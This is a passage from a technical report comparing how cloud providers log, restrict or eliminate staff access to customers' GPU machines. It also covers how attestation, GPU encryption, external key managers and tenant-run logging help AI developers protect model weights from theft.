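- Incidental exposure, when an engineer working on the platform comes across customer data by accident. Microsoft's example is a network engineer who captures traffic on a network device while troubleshooting.
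- Legal demands from outside, such as government warrants.

When Google staff use emergency access, the customer can at least read a log entry about it. For such emergencies, Microsoft instead points to its internal controls and outside audits.

Microsoft says that incidental exposure rarely involves "meaningful quantities of customer data". That is easy to believe for an ordinary business but less so for AI training, where a single network link can carry 400 gigabits per second. An engineer who could capture such a link's traffic at full speed would collect up to 50 gigabytes in one second, much of it possibly unencrypted gradients or weights.

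### Oracle's keystroke log

Oracle has the most detailed record of the four, but not for the machines that AI developers usually rent. Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026) lists the services covered: dedicated versions of Oracle's Exadata and Autonomous databases, and Compute Cloud@Customer, in which Oracle runs its equipment inside the customer's data centre. The list doesn't include ordinary GPU machines in Oracle's cloud, and Oracle's *Managing Infrastructure Access with Operator Access Control* confirms that Cloud@Customer is the only option for computing infrastructure.

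The scheme still shows that a provider can let customers control when its staff log in. Once a customer turns it on, Oracle removes the accounts its staff would use for remote logins and blocks their network access. An employee who needs access requests one of five levels of privilege. If the customer approves, Oracle creates a temporary account for that employee and deletes it afterwards. The customer can revoke access at any time, which also stops any programs the employee had started.

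The customer receives the employee's commands and keystrokes, including those entered at the hypervisor level, typically within 30 seconds. One of the five privilege levels lets staff use every option of virsh, a standard tool for managing virtual machines that can also save a copy of a machine's memory. If an Oracle engineer copied a covered customer's memory this way, the command would appear in the customer's log. It is therefore technically possible to give tenants records of activity below their operating system.

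Oracle warns that staff with the highest level of access, Full System Access, can stop the export of audit logs. On equipment at the customer's site, Oracle relies on logs from the gateway servers that staff connect through, which Oracle itself runs. The scheme also covers only people typing at a shell, not automated tools.

Oracle asks customers to answer access requests within 15 minutes so it can maintain service quality. If a slower answer causes disruption, Oracle may leave that disruption out of its availability figures. Customers who can't keep someone on call can pre-approve some or all types of access. They still get the keystroke log, but they can't refuse individual requests for the types they have pre-approved.

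A separate Oracle product, Managed Access, approves every access request automatically by default and sets the access period to 96 hours. Oracle says customers can change both settings.

### CoreWeave's scheme, step by step

CoreWeave launched Support Access Management on 26 March 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Changelog*. It covers machines that frontier developers rent for training, and CoreWeave's *Support Access Management*, updated in July, describes how it works:

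1. The tenant asks CoreWeave Support to turn it on, and chooses its approvers. CoreWeave recommends several people in different time zones, because it requires the tenant to watch for requests at all times.
2. A CoreWeave employee who needs access submits a request through Teleport, a gateway for remote logins. Staff can reach Teleport only through CoreWeave's corporate network, on a device that CoreWeave monitors.
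3. The approvers get an email. In CoreWeave's console they can see what the employee wants to reach, with what permissions, and why.
4. They have 2 hours to answer. If nobody does, the request expires, and CoreWeave may send another or try to fix the problem without access.
5. If someone approves, the employee gets access for 8 hours by default. CoreWeave then revokes it and ends the session.

Requested permissions vary widely, so approvers need to read them carefully. According to the June version of the same CoreWeave documentation, the employee can ask for a Kubernetes role that reads most resources but not stored passwords and keys, or for one with full control of the cluster. The employee can also ask to log in to the physical servers by SSH, typically through an account with sudo, which lets them run commands as root. Eight hours is long enough to copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint about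 25 times at 100 gigabits per second. Google's and Oracle's customers can end approved access early, but CoreWeave doesn't describe a way for its tenants to do so.

The Teleport audit log records every access request, approval and denial. The Kubernetes audit log records all interactions with the cluster's API. CoreWeave lists the Kubernetes log among its records of support activity, which suggests that it includes commands run by CoreWeave's own employees. CoreWeave can forward both logs to the tenant's SIEM in real time through Telemetry Relay.

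Teleport session logs separately record what an employee types on a host over SSH, but CoreWeave provides them only on request, within 24 hours. Suppose a tenant approves a request at 10:00 and the employee logs in and copies a checkpoint by 10:30. The tenant's SIEM records the approval immediately. If the tenant becomes suspicious and requests the session log at noon, it may not learn what the employee typed until noon the next day. The log would be good evidence for an investigation but would arrive too late to stop the theft.

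A tenant should also set up log forwarding on the first day, because CoreWeave does not commit to keeping Teleport and Kubernetes audit logs for tenants who ask for them later. It does keep session logs available for 12 months.

The scheme also delays the tenant's work, and CoreWeave doesn't count the wait for approval as downtime under its service agreement. If a fault has stopped a 10,000-GPU job and the approvers leave a request open for the full 2 hours, the tenant loses $50,000 at the invented price used earlier. That is small compared with the value of a frontier model, but after a few such losses a manager may start telling approvers to approve requests faster.

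Customers who don't opt in don't get to approve support access. CoreWeave says that its employees have no standing access to any customer's environment, and that every support access is time-limited and needs a request.

### Other neoclouds

Crusoe has something similar for its managed Kubernetes clusters. Its documentation index lists a guide to granting and revoking Crusoe support's access, and "a complete checklist" for removing all of it. Support staff probably have more than one kind of access, since removing it takes a checklist. The index lists no separate guide to logs of what they do.

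Nebius documents no staff access log and no approval scheme. It describes its audit logs as a record of activity within the tenant. According to Nebius' *Data requests*, customers in 2024 could also ask its support team for log records about their resources and receive them within a month. That is far too slow to catch a thief, and Nebius didn't say that the records would include its employees' actions.

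Lambda documents no such log or scheme either. Lambda's *Support* promises cluster customers a dedicated team that includes a technical account manager, so they would at least have someone to ask. Nebius and Lambda may agree to more in private contracts.

AWS instead claims that its staff can't log in to customers' machines at all. The table compares the four schemes that have documented approval rules.

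| | Google Cloud | Azure | Oracle | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Log on by default; approval optional | Administrator turns it on | Customer sets the rules | Opt-in through Support |
| Rented GPU machines | Yes, and TPUs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Storage | Yes | Yes | Only within covered products | Not on the list of covered systems |
| If nobody answers | Google continues to deny access | Expires after 4 days | No access, unless pre-approved | Expires after 2 hours |
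| Length of access | Until the approval expires or the reason lapses | Stated in the request | Stated in the request | 8 hours by default |
| What the customer can read | Accesses, with reason and resource | Requests and answers | Commands and keystrokes, typically within 30 seconds | Requests and Kubernetes activity in real time; host commands on request, within 24 hours |
| Main exceptions | Emergencies override approval; automated systems and secret legal orders leave no entry | Emergencies, incidental exposure, legal demands | Automated tools | Approval by Slack or email if the system fails |

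### What about staff who don't ask?

The main objection to these schemes is that they record only people who use the approved route. An administrator who reads a checkpoint directly from the storage servers doesn't have to send the customer a request, and neither does an intruder who has taken over the BMC network. The root key that SemiAnalysis found on one provider's cluster shows that unofficial routes exist at some companies. An empty staff access log therefore doesn't rule out access by another route.

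Providers reply that they have closed the other routes or that they monitor them. Oracle makes the strongest claim to have closed them, since its design has no other way for a person to log in remotely. If the software fails at a customer's site, Oracle sends engineers there, and the customer's staff escort them to the equipment. These visits are slow and expensive, so Oracle would have little reason to make them if it had kept a spare remote login. In Oracle's own data centres, however, the customer has to trust Oracle's rules about who may touch the machines.

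CoreWeave gives customers less assurance. If part of the approval system is down and staff need immediate access, CoreWeave asks the customer for written approval by Slack or email. The failed part could be Teleport, so staff probably have another way to reach the machines. CoreWeave doesn't explain what it is, or whether the customer would get a log of its use.

Google relies more on monitoring. Google Cloud says that employees have no access to customer data by default and need a trusted device, a hardware security key and a valid reason to get it. It also says that they need another person's approval, though later in the same document it requires a colleague's approval only "if required by the tools". A central security team monitors internal "deployment integrity" logs, which record exceptions to the rule that only reviewed code may run in privileged systems. Separate teams investigate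 violations, and internal and outside auditors check the controls.

These defences are serious, and probably better than those most AI developers have on their own networks, but customers can't check them from their own records. Google Cloud said in 2020 that customers can't see the deployment integrity logs, and it still describes the logs as internal.

The schemes should work well against a curious support engineer or a thief with one employee's password, because neither can easily avoid the approved route. They help much less against an intruder who controls the provider's core systems and can read data from a lower layer of the system or interfere with the logging. They also do little if the provider's own management wants to look, because the people watching the other routes work for those managers. This is a concern for a developer that rents from a competitor.

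## Removing staff access and proving what is running

Some engineers think providers should remove their staff's access to customers' machines instead of logging each visit. A log entry comes after the access, when a thief may already have copied the model weights. Asking the customer for approval first helps, but an engineer who gets in may be able to do more than the request described. If staff have no access, there is nothing to approve or monitor, and a manager, blackmailer or government can't force an employee to log in.

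The customer still needs a reason to believe that the login doesn't exist. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a talk by an AWS vice president, called claims without assurance "veneer security". Supporters of this approach therefore also want attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software and firmware a machine has loaded. The customer can check that statement before trusting the machine with a model.

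### How AWS keeps its staff out

On a conventional virtualised server, the hypervisor comes with an administrator account, and whoever logs in to it can reach every virtual machine on the host. AWS launched a different design, the Nitro System, in 2017. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three main parts:

- **Nitro Cards** are small separate computers inside the server that handle storage and networking. They also encrypt the data that passes through them. The unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' own memory, where neither AWS staff nor programs on the main processors can read them. The main card, called the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's control plane. It checks the server's firmware before it lets the main processors start.
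- **The Nitro Security Chip** stops the main processors from changing firmware. This matters most in bare-metal rentals, where a tenant with root could otherwise leave tampered firmware for the next customer.
- **The Nitro Hypervisor** divides memory and processors among virtual machines and assigns GPUs to them. It has no shell (a prompt for typing commands), no networking software and no general-purpose file system.

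AWS employees can maintain servers only through a fixed set of administrative APIs. AWS says that none of these APIs gives access to customer data, and that even staff with the highest privileges cannot bypass them. Some Oracle staff can use a standard tool to save a copy of a virtual machine's memory. If AWS's description is right, its staff have no such tool.

Nitro's components also wait for commands and never initiate communication themselves. The hypervisor waits for the Controller, and the Controller waits for AWS's control plane, which has to fetch the Controller's logs. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that this helps with security because any attempt by the Controller to open an outbound connection on the management network points to a bug or a break-in and should set off an alarm. That alarm goes to AWS's operators, not to the tenant.

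The design makes some repairs harder. AWS's engineers can't log in to a customer's host to study a subtle fault, so they sometimes have to reproduce it with the customer on separate debugging hardware. This could be a problem for AI training, because some faults appear only when thousands of GPUs work together, and AWS is unlikely to keep a spare cluster of that size for debugging.

AWS's promise is also limited to the memory of virtual machines, encrypted disks inside the host, and encrypted volumes in EBS, its service for virtual disks. It doesn't cover S3, AWS's object storage, where developers often keep large files such as checkpoints. AWS's examples of services that its operators have no technical means to enter include its key management service, virtual machines and managed Kubernetes, but not S3. For S3, AWS points to encryption with keys that it can't use without the customer's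 authorisation. A developer should therefore encrypt its checkpoints and not assume that Nitro protects them after they leave the host.

### Who reads the administrative logs

AWS logs every use of Nitro's administrative APIs, including failed attempts. It sends the entries to a log stream that the Nitro development team runs and monitors them continuously for suspicious patterns. More generally, AWS says that it can trace every operator action to a named person, and that managers and a separate security organisation get regular summaries.

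Customers get much less. Their CloudTrail log shows what AWS services do on their behalf and any use of the special roles through which AWS support staff help them. AWS doesn't describe a way for customers to receive the Nitro administrative logs.

Tenants would want these logs mainly in case AWS's design doesn't work as described. If it does, AWS could fairly argue that the logs would tell customers little, because no administrative command can reach their data. If a host restarts and AWS reports a hardware fault, the administrative log should show whether an employee ordered the restart, but the tenant has only AWS's explanation. Oracle already sends some customers its employees' keystrokes within 30 seconds, so AWS could probably give each tenant the log entries for that tenant's hosts.

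### NCC Group's review

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the resulting report, assessed seven claims:

1. No employee of the provider can log in to the host.
2. No administrative API can access customer content on the host.
3. No employee can access customer content on the host's own storage or on encrypted EBS volumes.
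4. No employee can access encrypted data that crosses the network.
5. The administrative APIs always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs access to them.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven of AWS's claims. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* quotes the English edition's finding of "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" them.

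The review describes some features of Nitro that are stricter than the staff access schemes at other clouds. Nitro's design forbids emergency procedures for getting around its security, while Google and Microsoft both keep emergency procedures that skip the customer's approval. It also forbids one-off patches for a single machine, which an attacker would need to put a modified hypervisor under only one AI developer. Quotas limit how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, so that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

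But the reviewers mostly relied on what AWS told them. They interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, watched shared screens and read AWS's documents. The internal documents stayed on an AWS system, and the reviewers made no copies. They did no hands-on testing and didn't examine how AWS had implemented particular components. The review didn't cover the hypervisor, the cards, the software and firmware on the cards, or physical security. Redford and Kuan say they can't confirm that what AWS built matches the design.

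NCC Group's review is good evidence that AWS's engineers designed a system without a staff login, but weak evidence that the running system has none, because the reviewers expressly didn't check the implementation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) overstates what the review showed. It notes that outsiders find it hard to verify how a provider has implemented its limits on staff, then cites the review as a case where a third party did so.

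The review is also more than three years old. Wilson's 2026 talk listed four items as independent validation, but only the NCC Group review came from outside AWS. The other three were two AWS white papers and AWS's service terms.

### A mathematical proof for part of the hypervisor

AWS has since produced much stronger evidence about one piece of its software. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announced in 2026 that the engine was available on all machines that use Graviton5, a processor AWS designed.

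AWS's engineers wrote a precise mathematical description of what the engine should do. They then proved that the code matches the description, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and they have since grown to about 330,000. A test checks the cases that someone thought of trying, while this proof covers every possible case within its scope. It establishes three main things:

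- **Confidentiality.** Imagine two situations that differ only in the private data inside one virtual machine. An observer outside that machine can't tell them apart, except through information that the design deliberately lets out.
- **Integrity.** Operations on one virtual machine don't change the private state of another.
- **Correctness.** Each command that the proof covers does what the description requires, without crashing or misusing memory.

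So far, the proof covers the main commands for creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues listed PCI device management among the parts still to come. GPUs connect to a server as PCI devices, so AI developers probably most want AWS to finish this part. Saidi's announcement doesn't mention GPU machines.

The proof assumes that the processor works correctly and that the compiler translates the code faithfully. It also can't show a tenant that a particular host is running the proved code. AWS can replace the whole hypervisor while customers' machines keep running, which helps it fix bugs but makes the tenant rely on AWS's release process as well as on the proof. An attacker who controlled that process could replace the hypervisor without logging in to the host. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code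 and proofs, which should make them more convincing to outsiders.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation lets the tenant check a particular machine instead of a general design. The details vary between products, but the process usually has four steps:

1. **Measure.** As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next piece before running it. A protected part of the hardware stores the hashes. Changing a single byte of the software would change its hash.
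2. **Sign.** The hardware signs the list of hashes with a private key that should never leave it. The list usually also contains a random number from the tenant, so that nobody can send an old answer again.
3. **Compare.** The tenant's checking program confirms that the signature comes from genuine hardware. It then compares the hashes with those of the software that the tenant has approved.
4. **Release keys.** If everything matches, a key server sends the machine the key to the encrypted model. It locks the key so that only the machine that passed the check can use it.

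An invented and shortened attestation record might look like this:

```
firmware: 9f2c41...   boot_loader: 41aa07...   system_image: c07e55...
debug_mode: off   random_number: 77b0e3...   signature: valid
```

If someone had changed the system image to copy weights to another server, its hash would no longer begin with c07e55. The key server would refuse the request, and the machine couldn't read the encrypted file.

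The key server could also help a tenant notice a compromise on the provider's side. An intruder who copies an encrypted checkpoint straight from the provider's disks leaves nothing in the tenant's storage log, but still needs the key to read the checkpoint. If the tenant runs the key server, a request for the key from an unapproved machine appears in the tenant's own records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server to decrypt weights. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the server offline except when an approved machine needs it.

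AWS added attestation for its ordinary virtual machines in 2025. A tenant prepares a system image, and a security component called NitroTPM produces the signed record. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing every interactive login from the image, which keeps out even the tenant's own staff. Removing logins is a good defence against a stolen employee password. But AWS designs the hardware, runs the hosts and vouches for the signature, so a tenant that distrusts AWS gains less.

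Intel and AMD make processors that reduce this dependence. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that with such hardware, the cloud company runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A cloud company can't forge Intel's signature unless it obtains a signing key or finds a flaw in the chip. Tenants can also check the firmware of bare-metal servers for themselves, without this kind of encrypted memory.

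### GPUs and the cost of encryption

AI workloads also need protection on the GPU, because the model's weights stay in GPU memory throughout the run. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested this mode together with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. The GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its traffic with the main processor and over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server.

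The tenant checks two kinds of signed record, one from Intel's hardware for the virtual machine and one from Nvidia's for the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the protected session only after the records pass these checks. If this works as intended, an engineer at the provider who copies the virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor gets only encrypted data.

Some clouds already offer this. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud supports protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and benchmarks one with a single GPU. One GPU is enough to serve a small model, but training a frontier model takes thousands.

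Asad and Grunseid also measured training, on one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. They ran each job with and without protection on the same machine:

| Model | Time without protection | Time with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
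| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. In all three tests, the delay came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange, and the calculations ran about as fast as before. Protecting a finished model while it serves users causes less delay, because its GPUs can exchange much less data. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed, but standard software without the right settings lost 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably wants the slowdown to look small, but they report the bad results along with the good ones.

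At the hypothetical price used earlier, $2.50 per GPU-hour, 90 days on 10,000 GPUs would cost $54 million. A 13 percent slowdown would add about $7 million, which a developer worried about theft might well pay to protect a frontier model.

A large run could slow down much more, because 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers and data has to move between them. Normally a network card can read a GPU's memory directly and send the data to another server. Nvidia's protected mode blocks this on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data has to pass through the main processors of both servers. The encrypted path between a GPU and its main processor carried about 10 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit network link can carry 50. A GPU with its own 400-gigabit link could therefore use only about a fifth of the link's capacity. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers,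 so nobody can tell from their results whether the total slowdown would be 20 percent or several times that.

They expect a newer standard, TDISP, to solve much of this problem by bringing the network card inside the protected area, so that it can read GPU memory directly again. The hardware and drivers they used don't yet support TDISP.

Nvidia also disables detailed tracing of GPU activity in protected mode, because the traces could leak the data that the mode protects. Engineers use such traces to find out why a job is slow. A developer using protected mode would therefore know less about what its GPUs were doing, although it would know more about what its machines had loaded.

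### What Anthropic asks of providers

Anthropic has set out what it thinks a provider should guarantee, but only for inference, the running of a finished model. It wrote *Confidential Inference Systems* with Pattern Labs, a security company that has since changed its name to Irregular. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the protected environment, including the host and the storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four guarantees from the provider:

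- Hardware isolates the protected program, so that not even the hypervisor can read its memory.
- The hardware measures the software correctly, and nobody has stolen the keys that sign the result.
- The provider offers a way to decrypt data only inside the protected environment.
- The provider restricts what its own staff can reach, including the control plane, from which they could copy or reconfigure a service.

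The last guarantee is optional in their scheme. This makes sense because a model that stays encrypted outside the protected environment is safe from most staff even if they can log in to the host. The guarantee still helps if the encryption has a flaw.

A developer can store the keys that decrypt its model's weights in the cloud company's own key service, which is convenient and can often check attestations automatically. But whoever controls that service can bypass its rules and decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this breaks the promise that the provider can't read the model. Running a key server elsewhere solves that problem, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly, and both are difficult.

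They also discuss putting the key server inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. They note that RAND, an American research organisation, requires keys isolated in this way for its two highest levels of model security, which should withstand theft attempts by the most capable state-backed hackers.

The software that handles the decrypted model needs checking too. An attestation can prove that a machine loaded a program with a certain hash, but not that the program is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the source code. They also suggest a build process that always produces the same file from the same code, so that each party can build the program and compare hashes. When someone finds a flaw in an old version, the developer has to withdraw that version's access to the keys. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version,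 pass attestation and use the flaw to steal the model.

The paper's scope excludes training and the connections between AI chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that a developer could train a model inside a protected environment and never hold an unencrypted copy outside it, but they don't explain how. A developer that follows their whole design could therefore still have the weights stolen during training, before it encrypts the finished model.

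### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on protected memory that need physical access to the server. In each, the attacker places a small device between the processor and a memory module to observe or interfere with the encrypted traffic. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and Battering RAM worked only against older DDR4 memory. The third, TEE.fail, works against the newer DDR5 and affects current Intel and AMD products. Its device uses ordinary parts that cost less than $1,000 in total.

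TEE.fail, a paper by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reports extracting the keys that processors use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. The attack also undermines Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. A key server could check every signature correctly and still send the developer's key to a machine that an attacker can read.

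AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because it never designed this protection to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. Its notice lists Xeon 6, the processor in the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, as affected.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for many customers. A remote hacker can't put a device in a server, and a cloud company with good physical security can make it hard for a technician to do so. But the tenant has to trust the provider for that security, which is a problem if the provider is the party it wanted protection from. Suppose a technician takes a host offline to replace faulty memory and adds such a device. The tenant would see memory errors and a gap in the machine's activity, as in a normal repair. The host would pass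 attestation afterward, because its software hasn't changed.

RAND's two highest security levels call for protection against physical attacks, so current processors don't meet them by themselves. The evidence for Nitro has a similar gap because NCC Group left physical security out of its review.

### After the machine has started

Attestation is also limited because it shows which software a machine loaded, but not what anyone did afterwards. No improvement in the hardware would change this. Suppose a host passes attestation at 09:00 and receives the key to a checkpoint. At 11:00 an intruder uses a bug in the approved training software to run commands and copy the weights. If the tenant repeats the check at noon, the hashes taken at startup will be the same, and the host will pass again.

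Some systems keep measuring software after startup, which could catch an intruder who installs a new program, but not one who misuses a program the tenant has already approved, such as the tool that saves checkpoints. To detect such misuse, the tenant needs records of which files the program read, where it sent them and who gave the command.

Even when its staff can't log in to a machine, the provider can still restart it, disconnect it from the network or replace it. An attestation record has no field for the employee who did so. If the same host restarts four times in a week and passes every check, the tenant knows that approved software started each time, but not who restarted the host or why.

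## Renting the whole machine and keeping one's own records

A tenant that doesn't want to depend on the provider's logs can rent bare metal, install its own operating system, run its own monitoring and logging, and give the provider's staff very little access. A staff access log contains only what the provider puts in it, and attestation covers only which software a machine loaded. If a provider employee logs in to a host running the tenant's operating system, the tenant sees the login in its own log, whether or not the employee asked for approval.

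Frontier labs generally rent this way, with read-only access for the neocloud's operators. Nanos and colleagues add that the labs insist on zero-trust policies, under which nobody gets access merely because they are on the internal network. The writers give no figures, but SemiAnalysis interviews providers and their customers for its rankings, so this is probably right. Nvidia says the industry is prioritising bare metal to get the full benefit of GPUs, so security isn't the only reason to choose it.

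An operator with read-only access to a host can't plant a program or delete a log, but can still steal a model by copying it if that access includes the checkpoint directory. Access limited to temperatures and error counts is harmless.

### What the tenant can record

On its own operating system, the tenant decides which accounts exist. It can leave out a key like the one SemiAnalysis found in its tests, which gave the provider root on every host, and create a limited account for repairs instead. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can then log what that account does. An invented example:

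```
time: 2026-12-01T02:14:07Z   host: gpu-0412   user: provider-repair
event: login   method: SSH key   result: OK

time: 2026-12-01T02:15:40Z   host: gpu-0412   user: provider-repair
event: open_file   file: /checkpoints/step-41000/part-0212   result: denied
```

Repairing a server doesn't require opening a checkpoint, so the second entry should trigger an alarm. Under CoreWeave's approval scheme, a tenant might wait up to 24 hours for a record of what an employee typed.

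The tenant can also log its hosts' network connections. A training host normally connects only to the other hosts, the storage system, the scheduler and the monitoring system, so a connection that sends terabytes anywhere else should be easy to spot. The backend network is harder to watch because its network cards can read the GPUs' memory without the operating system handling the data.

### Encryption keys held outside the provider

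Host logs don't show someone reading a checkpoint on the provider's storage servers. Keeping the encryption key outside the provider narrows that gap, because a thief still needs the key to read the copied files. Google Cloud offers a product for this, Cloud External Key Manager. For a stored checkpoint, it works roughly like this:

1. The storage service encrypts the checkpoint with a data key, and asks Google's key service to protect that data key.
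2. Google's key service encrypts the data key with a key of its own. It sends the result to the tenant's key manager, a system from another company that runs outside Google Cloud.
3. The key manager encrypts it again with the tenant's key, which never leaves the manager, and sends it back.
4. When someone wants to read the checkpoint, Google has to ask the key manager to remove its layer of encryption. The manager can log the request or refuse it.

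The tenant owns that log, and Google Cloud advises turning it on. The product covers Google's main storage services for checkpoints. AWS has a similar design, and its *External key stores* notes that the tenant can log every operation of its own key manager and of the proxy that connects the key manager to AWS.

The log records uses of the key, but not how much data anyone read. Some AWS services also briefly keep the unlocked data key in memory. A thief who took the key from there, or who copied the weights from a host during the run, would leave no extra entry in the log.

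Google Cloud and AWS both warn that external keys can make a job less reliable. If the key manager goes down, the job may be unable to read its checkpoints, and if the tenant loses the key, nobody can recover the data. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* calls this an explicit tradeoff between reliability and data protection. AWS recommends a network round trip to the key manager of 35 milliseconds or less, and says that for most customers the added risks will exceed the "perceived security benefits". But a frontier developer isn't a typical customer. AWS also lets tenants choose the type of key for each resource, so a developer could use an external key for its checkpoints and ordinary keys for its training data.

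With Key Access Justifications, each request also carries a reason code. Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications* explains that the tenant can set a policy to refuse certain codes. In some configurations, the outside key manager enforces this policy. Google Cloud lists two companies, Fortanix and Thales, whose key managers support the codes. The codes also cover Google's automated systems, which Access Transparency leaves out.

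Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists 12 codes. Five match the reasons in Access Transparency, such as customer support and legal requests. The others include:

- **MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS.** The tenant's own account made the request. But in the past seven days, a Google administrator reset the root account of the tenant's organisation, or Google used emergency access on something in the same project or folder.
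- **REASON_UNSPECIFIED.** No reason is available, perhaps because of a bug or a temporary error.
- **CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING.** An internal fault kept Google's systems from generating a precise reason. The request could come from the tenant's own job or from Google's support staff.

The "modified" code is probably the most useful for noticing a provider-side compromise. An intruder inside Google who wanted to take over a tenant's account might well reset it first, and the intruder's later requests would then carry this code. Google recommends allowing the "workflow servicing" code because refusing it could cause an outage, but a tenant that allows it might let in a Google employee without knowing why. The tenant could allow the code and investigate each time it appears.

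Google's systems generate the reasons, so an intruder who controlled those systems might be able to supply a false one. An outside key manager would still log the request. Tenants can get the feature only through Assured Workloads, Google's packages of controls for customers with special legal or security requirements.

CoreWeave is further behind. It added storage encryption with keys that the tenant generates and keeps (CoreWeave, 2025), but CoreWeave does the encrypting and decrypting, so its servers have to handle the key. A newer product, Remote Key Encryption, leaves the key in the tenant's own vault. CoreWeave plans a limited release in the last quarter of 2026 (*Uncompromising AI cloud security. Engineered for what's next*). CoreWeave would derive a second key from the one in the vault, and the tenant would decide how long the derived key lasts. A short lifetime should give the tenant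 a more useful log, because if the derived key lasted a day, a single entry could cover thousands of reads by the job and a thief's reads as well.

### What stays out of sight

A bare-metal server has no provider hypervisor, so something else has to do part of the hypervisor's work. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* notes that CoreWeave puts a DPU in every server to handle functions traditionally left to a hypervisor, such as separating tenants' networks. Even a tenant that rents an entire data centre needs some of these functions to separate its own interns, contractors and partner companies from one another.

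The provider therefore still controls the DPU, the BMC, the switches, the storage servers and the building. The table gives an example of what an intruder could do from each layer. The right-hand column is inferred from how these parts normally work.

| Layer | What an intruder could do | What the tenant's own records would show |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Restart the server from another disk | A gap in the logs, as in a repair |
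| Firmware | Install an altered version | A changed hash, if the tenant uses attestation and it covers that part |
| DPU | Copy the host's network traffic | Probably nothing |
| Switches | Copy traffic between hosts | Probably nothing |
| Physical access | Attach a device to the memory | A gap in the logs, as in a repair |
| Shared storage | Read files from the disks | A key request, if the tenant holds the key and the intruder tries to decrypt the files |

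Encrypting data before it leaves the host helps with the DPU, the switches and the storage. It helps less with the other three layers, because the host must hold the keys in its memory.

### Two trust settings for the DPU

BlueField, Nvidia's DPU, is part of the company's standard design for GPU clouds. When it runs as a DPU, the host has no network access at startup until software on the card loads its rules. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes two settings for how far the card trusts the host:

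- **Host-trusted** is the default for cards sold as DPUs. The host's administrator can help manage the card, including updating its firmware.
- **Zero-trust** locks the host's administrator out. The data centre's administrator controls the card through its own processor or the BMC. The host can no longer install firmware on the card, trace its activity or read its hardware counters.

The default makes sense if one company runs both the host and the card. In a bare-metal cloud, however, a tenant usually administers the host. Nanos and colleagues explain that anyone with root on the host can reach the card's processor through a link called RShim and install a complete new system on the card.

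Reinstalling the server doesn't remove that system, because the card keeps its firmware and operating system in its own storage. If a customer installs software on the DPU to copy network traffic and then ends the rental, the DPU keeps copying even after the provider wipes the server's disk and installs a fresh operating system. It also keeps copying if the next tenant installs its own carefully checked operating system. That tenant's logs look normal, because the DPU copies the data after it has left the host.

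Nanos and colleagues advise providers to disable or restrict RShim and to rewrite the card's software and firmware between customers. A tenant can ask whether its provider does this. The tenant can also query the card's setting from the host. The words "read only" indicate zero-trust mode, although a tampered card could return a false answer.

Zero-trust mode is the right setting for a cloud with many customers, but it only protects the provider and other tenants from the current tenant. An intruder with the provider's access to the card can still watch the current tenant's traffic. The mode also blocks the counters and tracing, so the tenant knows less about what the card is doing.

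### Bolted, a cloud that tenants can check

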